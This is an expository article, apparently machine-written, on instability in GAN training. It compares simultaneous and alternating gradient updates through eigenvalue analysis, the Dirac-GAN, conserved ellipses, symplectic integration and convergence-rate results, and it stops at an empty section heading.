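# Why alternating gradient training of GANs with logarithmic losses is unstable

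## The GAN game and the updates that train it

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce new samples resembling a given collection of data, most often images. It consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into a sample. The discriminator receives either a real sample from the collection or one from the generator, and outputs the probability that it is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two kinds apart, and the generator to produce samples that the discriminator rates as real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) introduced the scheme and likened the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

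Ordinary networks learn by lowering a single loss, a number that measures error. A GAN has two players, one trying to lower a shared loss and the other trying to raise it, and training often fails to converge. Ian Goodfellow, in the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), called non-convergence the largest problem facing GANs. He wrote that in practice they often seem to oscillate, moving from one kind of sample to another without reaching an equilibrium.

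### The objective and its saddle point

Write x for a real sample, z for the generator's random input, G(z) for the resulting sample and D for the discriminator's output. The original objective is

L = E log D(x) + E log(1 − D(G(z))),

where E means an average over all samples. Both logarithms are at most zero. The first comes close to zero when the discriminator gives real samples a probability near 1, the second when it gives generated samples a probability near 0, so a good discriminator makes L large. The generator influences only the second term, and its training makes L small.

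Goodfellow and colleagues derived the optimal strategy for each player. Against a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs p_data/(p_data + p_gen) at each point, where p_data and p_gen are the densities of real and generated samples. If the generator copies the data distribution exactly, this ratio is ½ everywhere and L = 2 log ½ = −log 4 ≈ −1.39. Any other generator has a higher L against its own best discriminator.

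This solution is a saddle point. Let θ stand for the generator's parameters and ψ for the discriminator's. Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, give the standard definition, a pair of inequalities that must hold for every θ and ψ:

L(θ*, ψ) ≤ L(θ*, ψ*) ≤ L(θ, ψ*).

A saddle point is like a mountain pass, which is the lowest point along the ridge and the highest point along the path that crosses it. In the GAN game, a saddle point is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can do better by changing only its own parameters. For large networks, this condition may hold only in a small neighbourhood of the point, in which case the equilibrium is local.

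The 2014 paper also proves convergence, but for an idealised procedure in which the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator step and the generator's step changes the probability distribution directly. Under those conditions the generator's problem is convex, or bowl-shaped. Actual training changes network weights, and the problem is not convex in the weights. Goodfellow acknowledged in the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that there was then no theoretical argument that GAN training should converge, and none that it should not.

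### Simultaneous and alternating updates

Gradient training moves the parameters in small steps. The gradient of L is the direction in which L rises fastest; the generator steps against it with step size α, and the discriminator steps along it with step size β. With simultaneous updates, both players step from the same old parameters:

θ′ = θ − α ∂L/∂θ (θ, ψ)

ψ′ = ψ + β ∂L/∂ψ (θ, ψ)

With alternating updates, the generator steps first and the discriminator responds to the new generator:

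θ′ = θ − α ∂L/∂θ (θ, ψ)

ψ′ = ψ + β ∂L/∂ψ (θ′, ψ)

The only difference is the prime on θ in the last line. Goodfellow and colleagues updated the discriminator first, with k steps for every generator step, though their experiments used k = 1. With one step each, the order doesn't affect stability, because both orders give the same alternating sequence of updates and differ only in where each round starts.

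In practice, GAN training estimates the averages in L from minibatches. In the 2014 algorithm, each discriminator step draws m real samples and m random inputs and averages over them. The generator step then draws m fresh random inputs but needs no real data, because the first term of L does not depend on the generator. Each update therefore follows the true gradient plus a random error with mean zero. *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2017) cites a classical theorem showing that such noisy updates eventually follow the noise-free motion if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. This is the usual justification for studying the average motion first, without the noise, though the theorem does not cover runs with constant step sizes.

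Most practitioners train GANs with alternating updates, but most proofs concern simultaneous ones. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes this gap and attributes it to the difficulty of analysing alternation, in which each round chains two half-steps together. The gap has since narrowed. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) analyses alternation because it is widely used, and *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) treats it as the more natural model of GAN training. Alternation was never universal, though, and in late 2016 Goodfellow thought one simultaneous step per player worked best.

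In practice, the generator's loss also differs from the formula for L. When the discriminator confidently rejects generated samples, log(1 − D) gives the generator very little gradient, so it is called the saturating loss. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the generator should minimise −log D(G(z)) instead, which is called the non-saturating loss. With this change, the game is no longer zero-sum, because the generator's gain no longer equals the discriminator's loss. Strictly speaking, it then has a Nash equilibrium but no saddle point. The two versions still behave alike close to the equilibrium, which takes some linear algebra to show.

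### Reading stability from eigenvalues

The parameters of both players together form a single point that moves during training. At each position, the gradients define an arrow that points downhill in L for the generator and uphill for the discriminator. Following the arrows with infinitely small steps gives a smooth path called the gradient flow. At an equilibrium the arrow has length zero, so the behaviour nearby depends on how the arrows change around that point. The Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, describes this change. Linearisation replaces the true arrows with the approximations given by the Jacobian.

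Each eigenvalue λ = r + iω of the Jacobian corresponds to a pattern of displacement from the equilibrium that evolves as e^(λt). The real part r makes the displacement grow or shrink, and the imaginary part ω makes it rotate. The continuous-time stability test therefore uses only the real parts. If all of them are negative, every path that starts close enough returns to the equilibrium exponentially fast. If any is positive, nearby paths generally leave. For a real 2×2 matrix, both real parts are negative exactly when the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) is negative and the determinant is positive. *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (2026) applies this criterion to a GAN model.

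Because computers take finite steps, the test for convergence changes. One linearises a whole round of updates and finds the eigenvalues μ of the resulting matrix. After k rounds, the linearised displacement along each eigenvector has been multiplied by μᵏ. Training converges locally if every μ has modulus (distance from zero in the complex plane) below 1. *The Numerics of GANs* (Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger, 2017) bases its analysis on this test. If any modulus is above 1, training will generally not converge to the equilibrium. If the largest modulus is exactly 1, training may converge, diverge or do neither, depending on the terms that linearisation drops, as *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) explains. *Limited-Memory LRSGA* (2025), which estimates the eigenvalues of GAN training empirically, calls this case "marginal stability",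 a label that can mislead because training may still diverge.

The two tests can disagree. For simultaneous updates with a common step size h, an eigenvalue λ of the flow turns into μ = 1 + hλ, and so

|μ|² = (1 + hr)² + h²ω².

When r is negative, this is below 1 only if h < 2|r|/(r² + ω²). Fast rotation (large ω) therefore requires small steps, even where the flow itself is stable.

### The local quadratic model

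The simplest setting in which to see all this has one parameter per player. From here on x denotes the generator's parameter, no longer a data sample, and y the discriminator's. Close to a saddle point at the origin, any smooth loss looks like

L = (a/2)x² + bxy − (c/2)y²,

apart from a constant and terms that become negligible at short range. The generator's curvature a and the discriminator's curvature c say how sharply L bends along each player's own axis. The coupling b says how strongly a move by one player changes the gradient of the other. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their theory with games of exactly this kind, such as 10xy and 0.5x² + 10xy − 0.5y².

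The gradient flow is dx/dt = −ax − by and dy/dt = bx − cy. Its Jacobian has the rows (−a, −b) and (b, −c), with eigenvalues

λ = −(a + c)/2 ± √((a − c)²/4 − b²).

There is no conflict when both players lower the same function (a/2)x² + bxy + (c/2)y². The relevant matrix is then minus the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, and has rows (−a, −b) and (−b, −c). Its eigenvalues are the same as before except that the root contains +b². They are always real, because the order of differentiation does not matter, so the Hessian is symmetric, and a symmetric real matrix has only real eigenvalues. Descent on one function can therefore be slow or diverge along a line, but it does not circle near an equilibrium. In the game, the second player climbs, which flips the sign of one b, so the Jacobian is no longer symmetric. Once |b| exceeds |a − c|/2, the root is imaginary and the motion rotates.

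In the second game from Zhang and colleagues, with a = c = 1 and b = 10, the eigenvalues are −1 ± 10i, so the flow spirals in. Simultaneous steps converge only for h below 2/101, or about 0.02. Without the coupling, the limit would be 2.

Under alternating updates, one round multiplies (x, y) by the matrix with rows (1 − αa, −αb) and (βb(1 − αa), 1 − βc − αβb²). The last entry contains the product p = αβb², which is absent under simultaneous updates. It appears because the discriminator's update uses the generator's new value, and it determines how far one round rotates (x, y) around the saddle point.

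Nagarajan and Kolter computed the Jacobian at an equilibrium where the generator matches the data and the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere. The generator's block is zero, so a = 0, because a discriminator that outputs ½ everywhere gives every generator the same L. The discriminator's block is negative or zero, so c ≥ 0, and any pull toward the equilibrium has to come from the discriminator. Nagarajan and Kolter also note that the non-saturating loss gives the same Jacobian at this point. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks by Solving Ordinary Differential Equations* (2020) likewise derives that the two coupling entries remain equal and opposite at the Nash equilibrium under that loss. Results from the zero-sum game therefore also apply, near this equilibrium, to the non-saturating version that people actually train.

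### The Dirac-GAN

Everything then hangs on whether c is positive. Nagarajan and Kolter proved local stability under several assumptions, one of them that generators near the equilibrium put their samples in the same region as the real data. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin answered with a tiny GAN that violates it, the Dirac-GAN. All its real data sit at the single point 0. Its generator always outputs the single number θ. Its discriminator computes a raw score, the logit s = ψx, here with x again a sample, and converts it into a probability by D = σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Putting this into the objective gives

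L = −log 2 − log(1 + e^(ψθ)),

whose only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0. (Their paper gives the discriminator's output the opposite sign. Replacing ψ by −ψ converts one form into the other and leaves the eigenvalues alone.)

Near the origin, L is approximately −log 4 − ψθ/2. In the local quadratic model, a = c = 0 and b = −½, so the eigenvalues of the flow are ±i/2, with zero real part. The curvature c vanishes because the logit at the only real data point is ψ · 0, which is 0 for every ψ, so the data provide no gradient to return ψ to 0. L is constant along both axes. When ψ = 0, it equals −log 4 even if the generator is far from the data, so the ideal loss value is not evidence of a good generator.

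The Dirac-GAN's data are a single point on a line, so its relevance to photographs is open to question. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin argue that image data plausibly occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible images, and that nothing then pulls the discriminator's slope to zero in the directions leading off that surface. Experiments have to determine how far this holds in full networks. Nowinowski and Krawiec (2026), in *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks*, still use the Dirac-GAN and the eigenvalues of its Jacobian to argue for a new training method.

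### A remark that bundles several claims

Yadav, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilizing Adversarial Nets with Prediction Methods*, called it well known that "alternating stochastic gradient methods are unstable when using simple logarithmic losses", but gave no proof or reference. Their claim combines three possible causes (the alternation, the noise and the logarithm) and doesn't define "unstable", which could mean an orbit that never shrinks, a spiral outward or a sudden collapse. The first two can be detected from the modulus of μ, but a linear test may miss a collapse far from the equilibrium.

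Parts of the remark look doubtful. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) had already used the loss xy, which has no logarithm or noise, as an example of gradient descent circling an equilibrium instead of reaching it. Yadav and colleagues derive much the same orbit for small alternating steps, one page after the remark. Alternation also seems an unlikely cause, since Lee and colleagues report that on xy simultaneous updates diverge while alternating ones stay bounded. The logarithm may even help near the equilibrium, because its curvature makes c positive in Nagarajan and Kolter's analysis. Yadav and colleagues also give a different explanation elsewhere in their paper, in which one player's steps overpower the other's and the parameters slide off the saddle.

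In a full network, all of these causes can act together, so we can't tell from a failed run which of them caused the failure. In the small models, we can remove the noise, replace the logarithm with a linear function, or change the ratio of β to α, and see what instability remains.

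## Rotation around the saddle point

Setting a = c = 0 in the local quadratic model leaves L = bxy, the pure coupling game. This game has no logarithm, no noise and no curvature along either player's own axis, so any instability must come from the coupling and how the players take their steps. The Dirac-GAN reduces to this game near its equilibrium, with b = −½.

### An oscillator without friction

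The gradient flow is dx/dt = −by and dy/dt = bx. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

d²x/dt² = −b²x,

which is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring. The generator's parameter x corresponds to the weight's position, and the discriminator's parameter y to its velocity. A weight on a spring reaches its rest position at full speed and overshoots. In the same way, the generator reaches x = 0 just when |y| is largest. Its gradient is by, so it gets its strongest push at the very point where it ought to stop.

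Mescheder and colleagues describe this cycle for the Dirac-GAN. Suppose the generated point lies to the right of the data. The discriminator adjusts its slope ψ so that points further left score as more real, and the generator moves the point left. The discriminator keeps steepening the slope, so it is steepest when the point reaches the data, and the point overshoots. The discriminator then flattens the slope and reverses it, and the same thing happens from the left.

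Nothing in the flow brings this to an end. The squared radius changes at the rate

d(x² + y²)/dt = 2x(−by) + 2y(bx) = 0,

so each path is a circle around the saddle point, and the starting position fixes its radius. One turn takes 2π/|b| units of time. If the step sizes differ, x moves at α times its gradient and y at β times its own, and the conserved quantity becomes x²/α + y²/β. By analogy with the spring, this quantity is the energy of the game. The loss bxy swings between a positive and an equal negative value twice per turn, so its curve shows a steady oscillation and no trend.

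The logarithm does not change these circles. In the full Dirac-GAN the flow is dθ/dt = ψσ(ψθ) and dψ/dt = −θσ(ψθ). The logarithmic loss multiplies both speeds by the same factor, σ(ψθ), which is ½ at the origin. This changes how fast the point moves but keeps it on the same circle. Mescheder and colleagues prove that θ² + ψ² stays constant for any starting point.

### Simultaneous updates spiral outward

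A simultaneous update with equal step sizes h follows the arrow of the flow in a straight line. The arrow is at right angles to the radius r, and the step has length h|b|r. By Pythagoras, the new radius is r√(1 + h²b²), which is always larger than r. For unequal step sizes, substituting the update into the energy gives

(x − αby)²/α + (y + βbx)²/β = (1 + p)(x²/α + y²/β),

where p = αβb² and the cross terms cancel. If we measure x in units of √α and y in units of √β, the radius grows by a factor of exactly √(1 + p) in every round. Since p is positive for any pair of step sizes, simultaneous updates always diverge in this game.

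In the Dirac-GAN, step sizes of 0.2 for both players give p = 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.01. Near the equilibrium, the radius grows by about 0.5% per round and doubles in about 139 rounds. One full turn takes about 63 rounds, so the radius grows by about 37% per turn. The run could easily look stable over the first few dozen rounds.

Smaller steps slow the growth but do not stop it. Halving both step sizes cuts the growth per loop to about 17%, but each loop then takes twice as many rounds. Shrinking the step sizes over time works better. If both fall as 1/k, where k is the round number, then p falls as 1/k² and the product of all the growth factors is finite, so the radius levels off above its starting value. If the step sizes fall only as 1/√k, the radius keeps growing as a small power of k. Neither schedule brings the players to the saddle point, because both approximate a flow that only circles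 it.

For the Dirac-GAN, Mescheder and colleagues prove that the distance from the equilibrium increases in every simultaneous round, for every step size and every starting point other than the equilibrium itself, not just those nearby. Replacing ½ with σ(ψθ) in the earlier calculation shows that each round multiplies the squared radius by 1 + h²σ(ψθ)². This factor depends on the players' current positions but is always greater than 1.

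### The ellipse that alternation conserves

Under alternating updates the outward drift disappears. With a = c = 0, the matrix for one round has the rows (1, −αb) and (βb, 1 − p). Its trace is 2 − p and its determinant is 1, so the eigenvalues solve

μ² − (2 − p)μ + 1 = 0.

The product of the two eigenvalues is 1. When p lies between 0 and 4, they are a complex conjugate pair, so both have modulus 1. They are e^(±iφ), where φ is the angle of rotation per round and sin(φ/2) = √p/2.

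Unit modulus means that the linear map neither damps nor amplifies, but it says little about the shape of the orbit. For that we need the quantity that alternation conserves, which comes from following each half-step separately. The generator's step satisfies x′ − x = −αby. Multiplying both sides by (x′ + x)/α gives

(x′² − x²)/α = −bxy − bx′y.

The discriminator's step satisfies y′ − y = βbx′, and in the same way

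(y′² − y²)/β = bx′y′ + bx′y.

When we add the two lines, the mixed term bx′y cancels and only bx′y′ − bxy remains on the right. Therefore

x²/α + y²/β − bxy

has the same value after every round. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, proved this for players with any number of parameters. Their formula has a plus sign before the last term because their maximising player moves first. The sign also flips if one records the parameters halfway through a round, after the generator's step, which gives a mirror image of the same curve.

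To see what the curve is, rescale to u = x/√α and v = y/√β and take b as positive. The conserved quantity becomes u² + v² − √p·uv. Along the two diagonals, s = (u + v)/√2 and t = (u − v)/√2, it splits into

(1 − √p/2)s² + (1 + √p/2)t².

Both coefficients are positive exactly when √p < 2, and the curve is then an ellipse tilted at 45 degrees. Its long axis exceeds its short axis by the factor √((2 + √p)/(2 − √p)). For the Dirac-GAN with steps of 0.2, the quantity is proportional to θ² + ψ² + 0.1θψ, and the ellipse is only about 5% longer than it is wide. (Here b is negative, so the long axis lies along the other diagonal.)

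For example, with α = β = b = 1 and a starting point of (1, 0), alternating updates give (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1), (0, −1) and then (1, 0) again, so the orbit repeats every six rounds. At each of these points, x² + y² − xy = 1. Simultaneous updates from the same point give (1, 1), (0, 2), (−2, 2), (−4, 0), (−4, −4) and (0, −8), so after six rounds the players are eight times as far from the saddle point as at the start.

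The two update rules compare as follows for other values of √p, with distances measured in the rescaled coordinates:

| √p | Simultaneous: growth of the radius per round | Alternating: long axis ÷ short axis | Alternating: rounds per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 1.005 | 1.05 | 62.8 |
| 0.5 | × 1.12 | 1.29 | 12.4 |
| 1 | × 1.41 | 1.73 | 6 |
| 1.9 | × 2.15 | 6.24 | 2.5 |

Most orbits do not close exactly, because a whole number of rounds rarely adds up to a whole number of turns. The points instead gradually fill in the outline of an ellipse. Each starting position lies on one of a family of nested ellipses, and a small disturbance moves the players permanently to another. Zhang and Yu (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games*, call these orbits "limit cycles", although the term usually means an isolated orbit that attracts or repels its neighbours.

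Zhang and Yu also point out that multiplying one player's step size by some factor and dividing the other's by the same factor leaves the eigenvalues unchanged for both update rules. Stability in this game therefore depends only on the product of the step sizes, not on whether the discriminator takes larger steps than the generator. The ratio matters too once the players have curvature of their own. According to Mescheder and colleagues, taking n_g generator steps and n_d discriminator steps per round multiplies p by n_g·n_d. With the generator fixed, each discriminator step in the pure coupling game adds the same amount to y, so five steps equal one step five times as long. Extra steps therefore make the players rotate faster but don't bring them closer to the saddle point.

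With more parameters, the loss becomes xᵀBy for some matrix B. A change of coordinates given by the singular value decomposition of B separates this game into independent pairs of one generator and one discriminator parameter, each with its own coupling strength and rate of rotation. The pair with the strongest coupling diverges fastest under simultaneous updates. With alternating updates, every pair stays on its own ellipse as long as the strongest coupling satisfies √p < 2. Bailey and colleagues show that, from almost every starting point, the players then return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence.

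In this game, alternation prevents the outward spiral, so it is not the source of the instability that Yadav and colleagues attributed to alternating methods.

### Why taking turns preserves the orbit

Physicists and astronomers met this problem long before GANs, when they computed planetary orbits in small time steps. The obvious method, forward Euler, updates positions and velocities together from their current values. On a frictionless system it adds energy at every step, so a computed planet spirals away from its sun. Simultaneous gradient updates are forward Euler applied to the gradient flow. Symplectic Euler updates the velocities first, then uses the new velocities to update the positions (or the reverse). *A Symplectic Analysis of Alternating Mirror Descent* (Katona, Wang and Wibisono, 2024) develops the correspondence between this method and alternating updates in detail.

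A method is symplectic if it preserves a certain measure of area in the space of positions and velocities. For one pair of parameters this is ordinary area, and the determinant of a round gives the factor by which that area changes. A simultaneous round has determinant 1 + p, so a small patch of starting points grows in area by that factor every round. In an alternating round, the generator's half-step moves each point horizontally by an amount that depends only on y, and the discriminator's half-step moves it vertically by an amount that depends only on x. Both half-steps are shears, which change the shape of a patch but not its area. In a drawing by Bailey and colleagues, simultaneous updates enlarge a cat as it goes around the saddle point, while alternating updates stretch it without changing its area.

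Orbits stay bounded because the steps of a symplectic method, besides preserving area, follow the flow of a slightly altered energy, under certain conditions exactly. Katona and colleagues call this energy the modified Hamiltonian. Preserving area alone would not be enough, since a map can do that while stretching a patch in one direction and squeezing it in another. For general games, the modified Hamiltonian is an infinite series in the step size, which may not converge. For the pure coupling game with one parameter per player, the series converges to a multiple of the tilted ellipse. Katona and colleagues print the ellipse's cross term with twice the correct coefficient. For the six-round orbit above, their version gives x² + y² − 2xy, which should be constant but is 1 at the first point and 0 at the second. With more parameters, the modified Hamiltonian and the ellipse are generally two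 separate conserved quantities.

Xue and Bailey (2026), in *Implicit Midpoint Gradient Descent*, treat the usual training rules as numerical integration methods. Simultaneous updates are forward Euler and increase the energy. Implicit updates, in which both players use the gradients at the new point, are backward Euler and shrink the energy by a factor of 1 + p per round. Xue and Bailey's own rule uses the gradients halfway between the old and new points. It keeps the distance to the equilibrium exactly constant at every step size, but the players must solve an equation together in each round. Alternating updates come close to preserving this distance without any extra computation.

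### The largest stable step

The ellipse grows longer and thinner as √p approaches 2. At √p = 2, the conserved quantity becomes (u − v)², and its level curves are pairs of parallel lines, along which the players can move arbitrarily far. Both eigenvalues equal −1. The players would stay at a bounded distance if the matrix simply reversed every vector, but it has only one direction of eigenvectors. The matrix is therefore defective, and its powers grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

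With α = β = 1 and b = 2, alternating updates from (1, 0) lead to (1, 2), (−3, −4), (5, 6) and (−7, −8). After the first update, each one moves the players to the opposite side of the saddle point and two units further out on each axis. Only players that start on the line x = y don't move outward; they alternate between two positions forever.

Several published statements include this boundary, although the orbits there are unbounded. Bailey and colleagues conclude that strategies stay bounded and recurrent for √p ≤ 2, but their proof bounds the energy only after multiplying it by 1 − √p/2. That factor is zero at the boundary, so the inequality does not bound the energy there. Zhang and colleagues include the same step size in their theorem on bounded iterates. Mescheder and colleagues say only that the eigenvalues lie on the unit circle up to and including the boundary, which is correct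 but does not imply bounded orbits. Xue and Bailey exclude the boundary by using a strict inequality.

Beyond the boundary, the eigenvalues are real, negative and unequal. Their product is still 1, so one of them lies outside the unit circle. At √p = 2.1, 5% past the limit, that eigenvalue is about −1.88, so the players' distance from the saddle point soon almost doubles every round. For the Dirac-GAN with logarithmic loss and equal step sizes, the limit is a step size of 4, twenty times the one in the example above. Stronger coupling lowers this limit, so in the game 10xy, equal step sizes must stay below 0.2.

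Within the limit, the eigenvalues of the linearised Dirac-GAN have modulus 1, so they don't determine whether the full model's orbit slowly shrinks or grows. Mescheder and colleagues therefore ran the alternating updates on the full model and found stable cycles around the equilibrium, with no sign of convergence.

### The average converges although the players do not

Iterates that circle the saddle point spend equal time on all sides of it, so their average should lie near it. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* that, for the game xy, the average of the alternating iterates approaches the saddle point at the rate 1/T, where T is the number of rounds, while the average of the simultaneous iterates diverges.

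The reason takes one line of algebra. Each generator step changes x by −αby, so the steps of T rounds add up to x_T − x_0 = −αb(y_0 + … + y_(T−1)). The average of y over those rounds is therefore

(x_0 − x_T)/(αbT).

If x stays bounded, the average of y shrinks as 1/T. The same argument applied to the discriminator's steps gives the corresponding result for the average of x. With αb of size 0.1, as in the Dirac-GAN example, the average of y after 1,000 alternating rounds is at most about 2% of the orbit's radius. The identity also holds for simultaneous updates, but there x_T grows exponentially, much faster than the T in the denominator. After 1,000 simultaneous rounds at p = 0.01 in the pure coupling game, the radius has grown about 145-fold, and the average lies almost one and a half initial radii from the saddle point.

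Bailey and colleagues derive a related guarantee that does not depend on how the opponent plays. Suppose the generator takes gradient steps, alternating turns with an opponent, and its loss is counted twice per round, before and after its own step. By the first half-step identity, the loss in one round is exactly (x² − x′²)/α. These differences telescope, so the total loss is (x_0² − x_T²)/α, which never exceeds x_0²/α however long the game lasts. A similar calculation bounds the player's regret, which is the amount by which any one fixed strategy would have done better in hindsight. No such bound was available for simultaneous play with constant steps in unconstrained games.

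How much these results help a GAN depends on whether one averages the generators' weights or mixes their samples. In the pure coupling game, the loss is linear in each player's parameters, so against any fixed y, a player that uses the average x does as well as one that mixes all the visited values of x. A neural network's loss is not linear in its weights, so a generator built from the average of many generators' weights need not produce samples that resemble a mixture of theirs. The final generator in the run is still on the orbit, as far from the saddle point as it was at the start.

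### How much alternation speeds up convergence

Once the players have curvature of their own, both update rules can converge to the saddle point, and the question becomes how fast. Two determinants explain most of the difference. In the local quadratic model, one simultaneous round has the determinant

(1 − αa)(1 − βc) + p,

and one alternating round has the determinant

(1 − αa)(1 − βc).

When the eigenvalues are complex, the squared modulus of each equals the determinant. Under simultaneous updates, the curvatures a and c must therefore offset the growth that the coupling adds through p before the iterates can converge. Alternating updates avoid this added growth as long as the steps are small enough for the eigenvalues to stay complex.

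In the game 0.5x² + 10xy − 0.5y² from the previous section, simultaneous updates with the best possible step size, 1/101, take about 463 rounds to bring the players ten times closer to the saddle point. Alternating updates take 45 rounds with a step size of 0.05, where the modulus is 0.95, and only 12 with a step size of 0.18. Simultaneous updates already diverge at a step size of 0.02.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the game is strongly convex-concave, meaning that the loss everywhere curves upward in the generator's parameters and downward in the discriminator's by at least some fixed amount. The condition number κ is the largest second derivative of the game (including the coupling) divided by that minimum curvature. In the example, κ is 10. Near the saddle point, simultaneous updates need on the order of κ² rounds to reduce the distance to it by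 a given factor, while alternating updates need on the order of κ. These rates hold only near the saddle point, and they apply to the last iterates, not just to their average.

Lee and colleagues removed the restriction to a neighbourhood, still for last iterates and still under strong curvature on both sides. They use three condition numbers. Two of them, κ_x and κ_y, describe each player's own curvature. The third, κ_xy, is the strongest coupling divided by the geometric mean of the two minimum curvatures. From any starting point, simultaneous updates need on the order of

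κ_x + κ_y + κ_xy²

rounds, up to a logarithmic factor for the desired accuracy. No constant step sizes can improve on this in the worst case, as Lee and colleagues show with a game of six parameters. For alternating updates they prove an upper bound of order

κ_x + κ_y + κ_xy(√κ_x + √κ_y).

In the example, κ_x and κ_y are 1 and κ_xy is 10, so the expressions come to 102 and 22. If the coupling is weak, the terms for each player's own curvature dominate both expressions and alternation helps little. If all three condition numbers equal κ, the global bound for alternation is of order κ^1.5, which lies between the κ² bound for simultaneous updates and the local κ bound of Zhang and colleagues. These bounds alone do not establish whether alternation is slower far from the saddle point or the proof is just looser there.

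In their proof, Lee and colleagues use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls in every round and reaches zero only at the saddle point. For alternating updates, they build it from two successive half-steps. In the pure coupling game, where both curvatures are zero, this function is exactly twice x²/α + y²/β − bxy, the conserved quantity that defines the tilted ellipse, so it no longer falls.

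GANs do not satisfy the assumption behind these rates. At the equilibrium that Nagarajan and Kolter studied, the generator's curvature a is zero, so κ is infinite. Zhang and colleagues also prove that when only the discriminator has strong curvature, both update rules converge at a steady exponential rate if the coupling matrix is invertible. This result does not apply to the Dirac-GAN, whose discriminator lacks that curvature too.

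Other results keep the pure coupling but confine the players to a bounded set, as is natural for games such as rock-paper-scissors, where each player chooses a probability for each move. Simultaneous updates then cannot diverge to infinity, so these results compare how quickly the averages approach equilibrium. The usual measure is the duality gap, the total amount that the two players could gain if each switched to the best reply against the other. For averages of simultaneous updates, the standard bound on this gap after T updates shrinks as 1/√T.

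*Alternating Mirror Descent for Constrained Min-Max Games* (2022) improved the rate to T^(−2/3) for alternating mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent that can keep all probabilities positive. Katona and colleagues used the modified Hamiltonian to reach T^(−4/5) under stronger smoothness assumptions. In October 2025, Nan and colleagues proved a rate of 1/T for ordinary alternating gradient steps, in which a player whose step leaves the set of valid probabilities moves to the nearest valid point. Their proof requires an equilibrium in which both players use every action, and a step size no larger than the smallest equilibrium probability divided by the norm of the payoff matrix. In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of ±1, this allows step sizes up to about 0.19 and guarantees a duality gap of at most about 54/T. For games without such an equilibrium, they prove the same rate only for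 players who start close enough to an equilibrium.

The proof by Nan and colleagues again uses the tilted ellipse as its energy. In their rock-paper-scissors runs, the orbit at first hits the edge of the set of valid probabilities and loses energy with every collision, until it settles on a path that no longer touches the edge. The energy is then constant and the players circle, while the duality gap of their average strategies falls as 1/T. In games without an interior equilibrium, the energy sometimes rises, so the proof does not extend to them. Nan and colleagues still observed the 1/T rate in random games with up to 60 × 120 actions over a million rounds, whereas simultaneous updates with the same constant step did not converge.

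Tao and Zheng (2026), in *Optimal Alternating Regret for Online Learning and Games*, have since obtained a rate of order (log d)/T for every zero-sum game with at most d actions per player, with no condition on the equilibrium or the starting point. Their players also take turns, but instead of gradient descent-ascent they use a modified version of Hedge, which shifts probability toward actions with low past losses. This guarantee also covers only the players' average strategies.

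## What the logarithmic loss contributes

The pure coupling game rotates without any logarithm, so the logarithm can't cause the rotation, but it can change how the players move. The slope of the loss sets the strength of each player's gradient, which matters most far from the equilibrium. The curvature of the loss can add damping, meaning any term that makes the orbits spiral inward, and this matters most close to the equilibrium.

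To compare losses, it helps to write L with a single function f of the logit:

L = E f(s_real) + E f(−s_gen),

where s_real and s_gen are the discriminator's logits on real and generated samples. Setting f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)) gives the original GAN objective. Setting f(t) = t gives the linear loss of the Wasserstein GAN, a later variant discussed at the end of this section.

### A loss with a ceiling and no floor

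In terms of the logit, the generated-sample part of L is

log(1 − D) = −log(1 + e^s).

When the discriminator confidently rejects a sample, s is far below zero and this curve is almost flat, just under 0. When the sample fools the discriminator, s is large and the curve is close to −s. The discriminator can therefore never raise this term above 0, while the generator can lower it without limit.

The slope of the generator's loss, log(1 − D), with respect to the discriminator's logit is −D, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sample is real. The gradient at the logit is therefore one fiftieth as large for a sample rated 1% likely to be real as for one rated 50%.

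The Dirac-GAN shows the effect on the generator. With the discriminator frozen at ψ = 1, points further right always score as more real, and the generator moves right at speed σ(θ). It takes about 152 units of time to travel from θ = −5, where the discriminator classifies it as fake, to the data at 0. It passes the data without slowing down, covers the next five units of distance in about 6 units of time, and then moves at almost exactly speed 1. From then on, L falls by about 1 per unit of time for as long as the discriminator stays frozen.

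By contrast, the non-saturating loss, −log D = log(1 + e^(−s)), pulls on the logit with strength 1 − D, which is greatest when the discriminator rejects the sample. The loss cannot fall below 0. Against the same frozen discriminator, the generator raises the logit from −5 to 0 in 6 units of time, but takes 152 to raise it from 0 to 5. The logit never stops rising, but it grows only as the logarithm of time. With the linear loss, it rises at speed 1 throughout.

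| Generator's loss | Lower limit | Pull on the logit | Time from −5 to 0 | Time from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log(1 − D), saturating | none | D | 152 | 6 |
| −log D, non-saturating | 0 | 1 − D | 6 | 152 |
| −s, linear | none | 1 | 5 | 5 |

L's lack of a lower bound does not by itself make training diverge. When the discriminator is also trained, its gradient grows with θ and it pushes the generator back, so under the gradient flow the parameters follow the same circle as before. Against the best possible discriminator, L is also bounded below by −log 4. The generator moves far away only if the discriminator reacts slowly, which depends on the step sizes.

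### Training against a near-perfect discriminator

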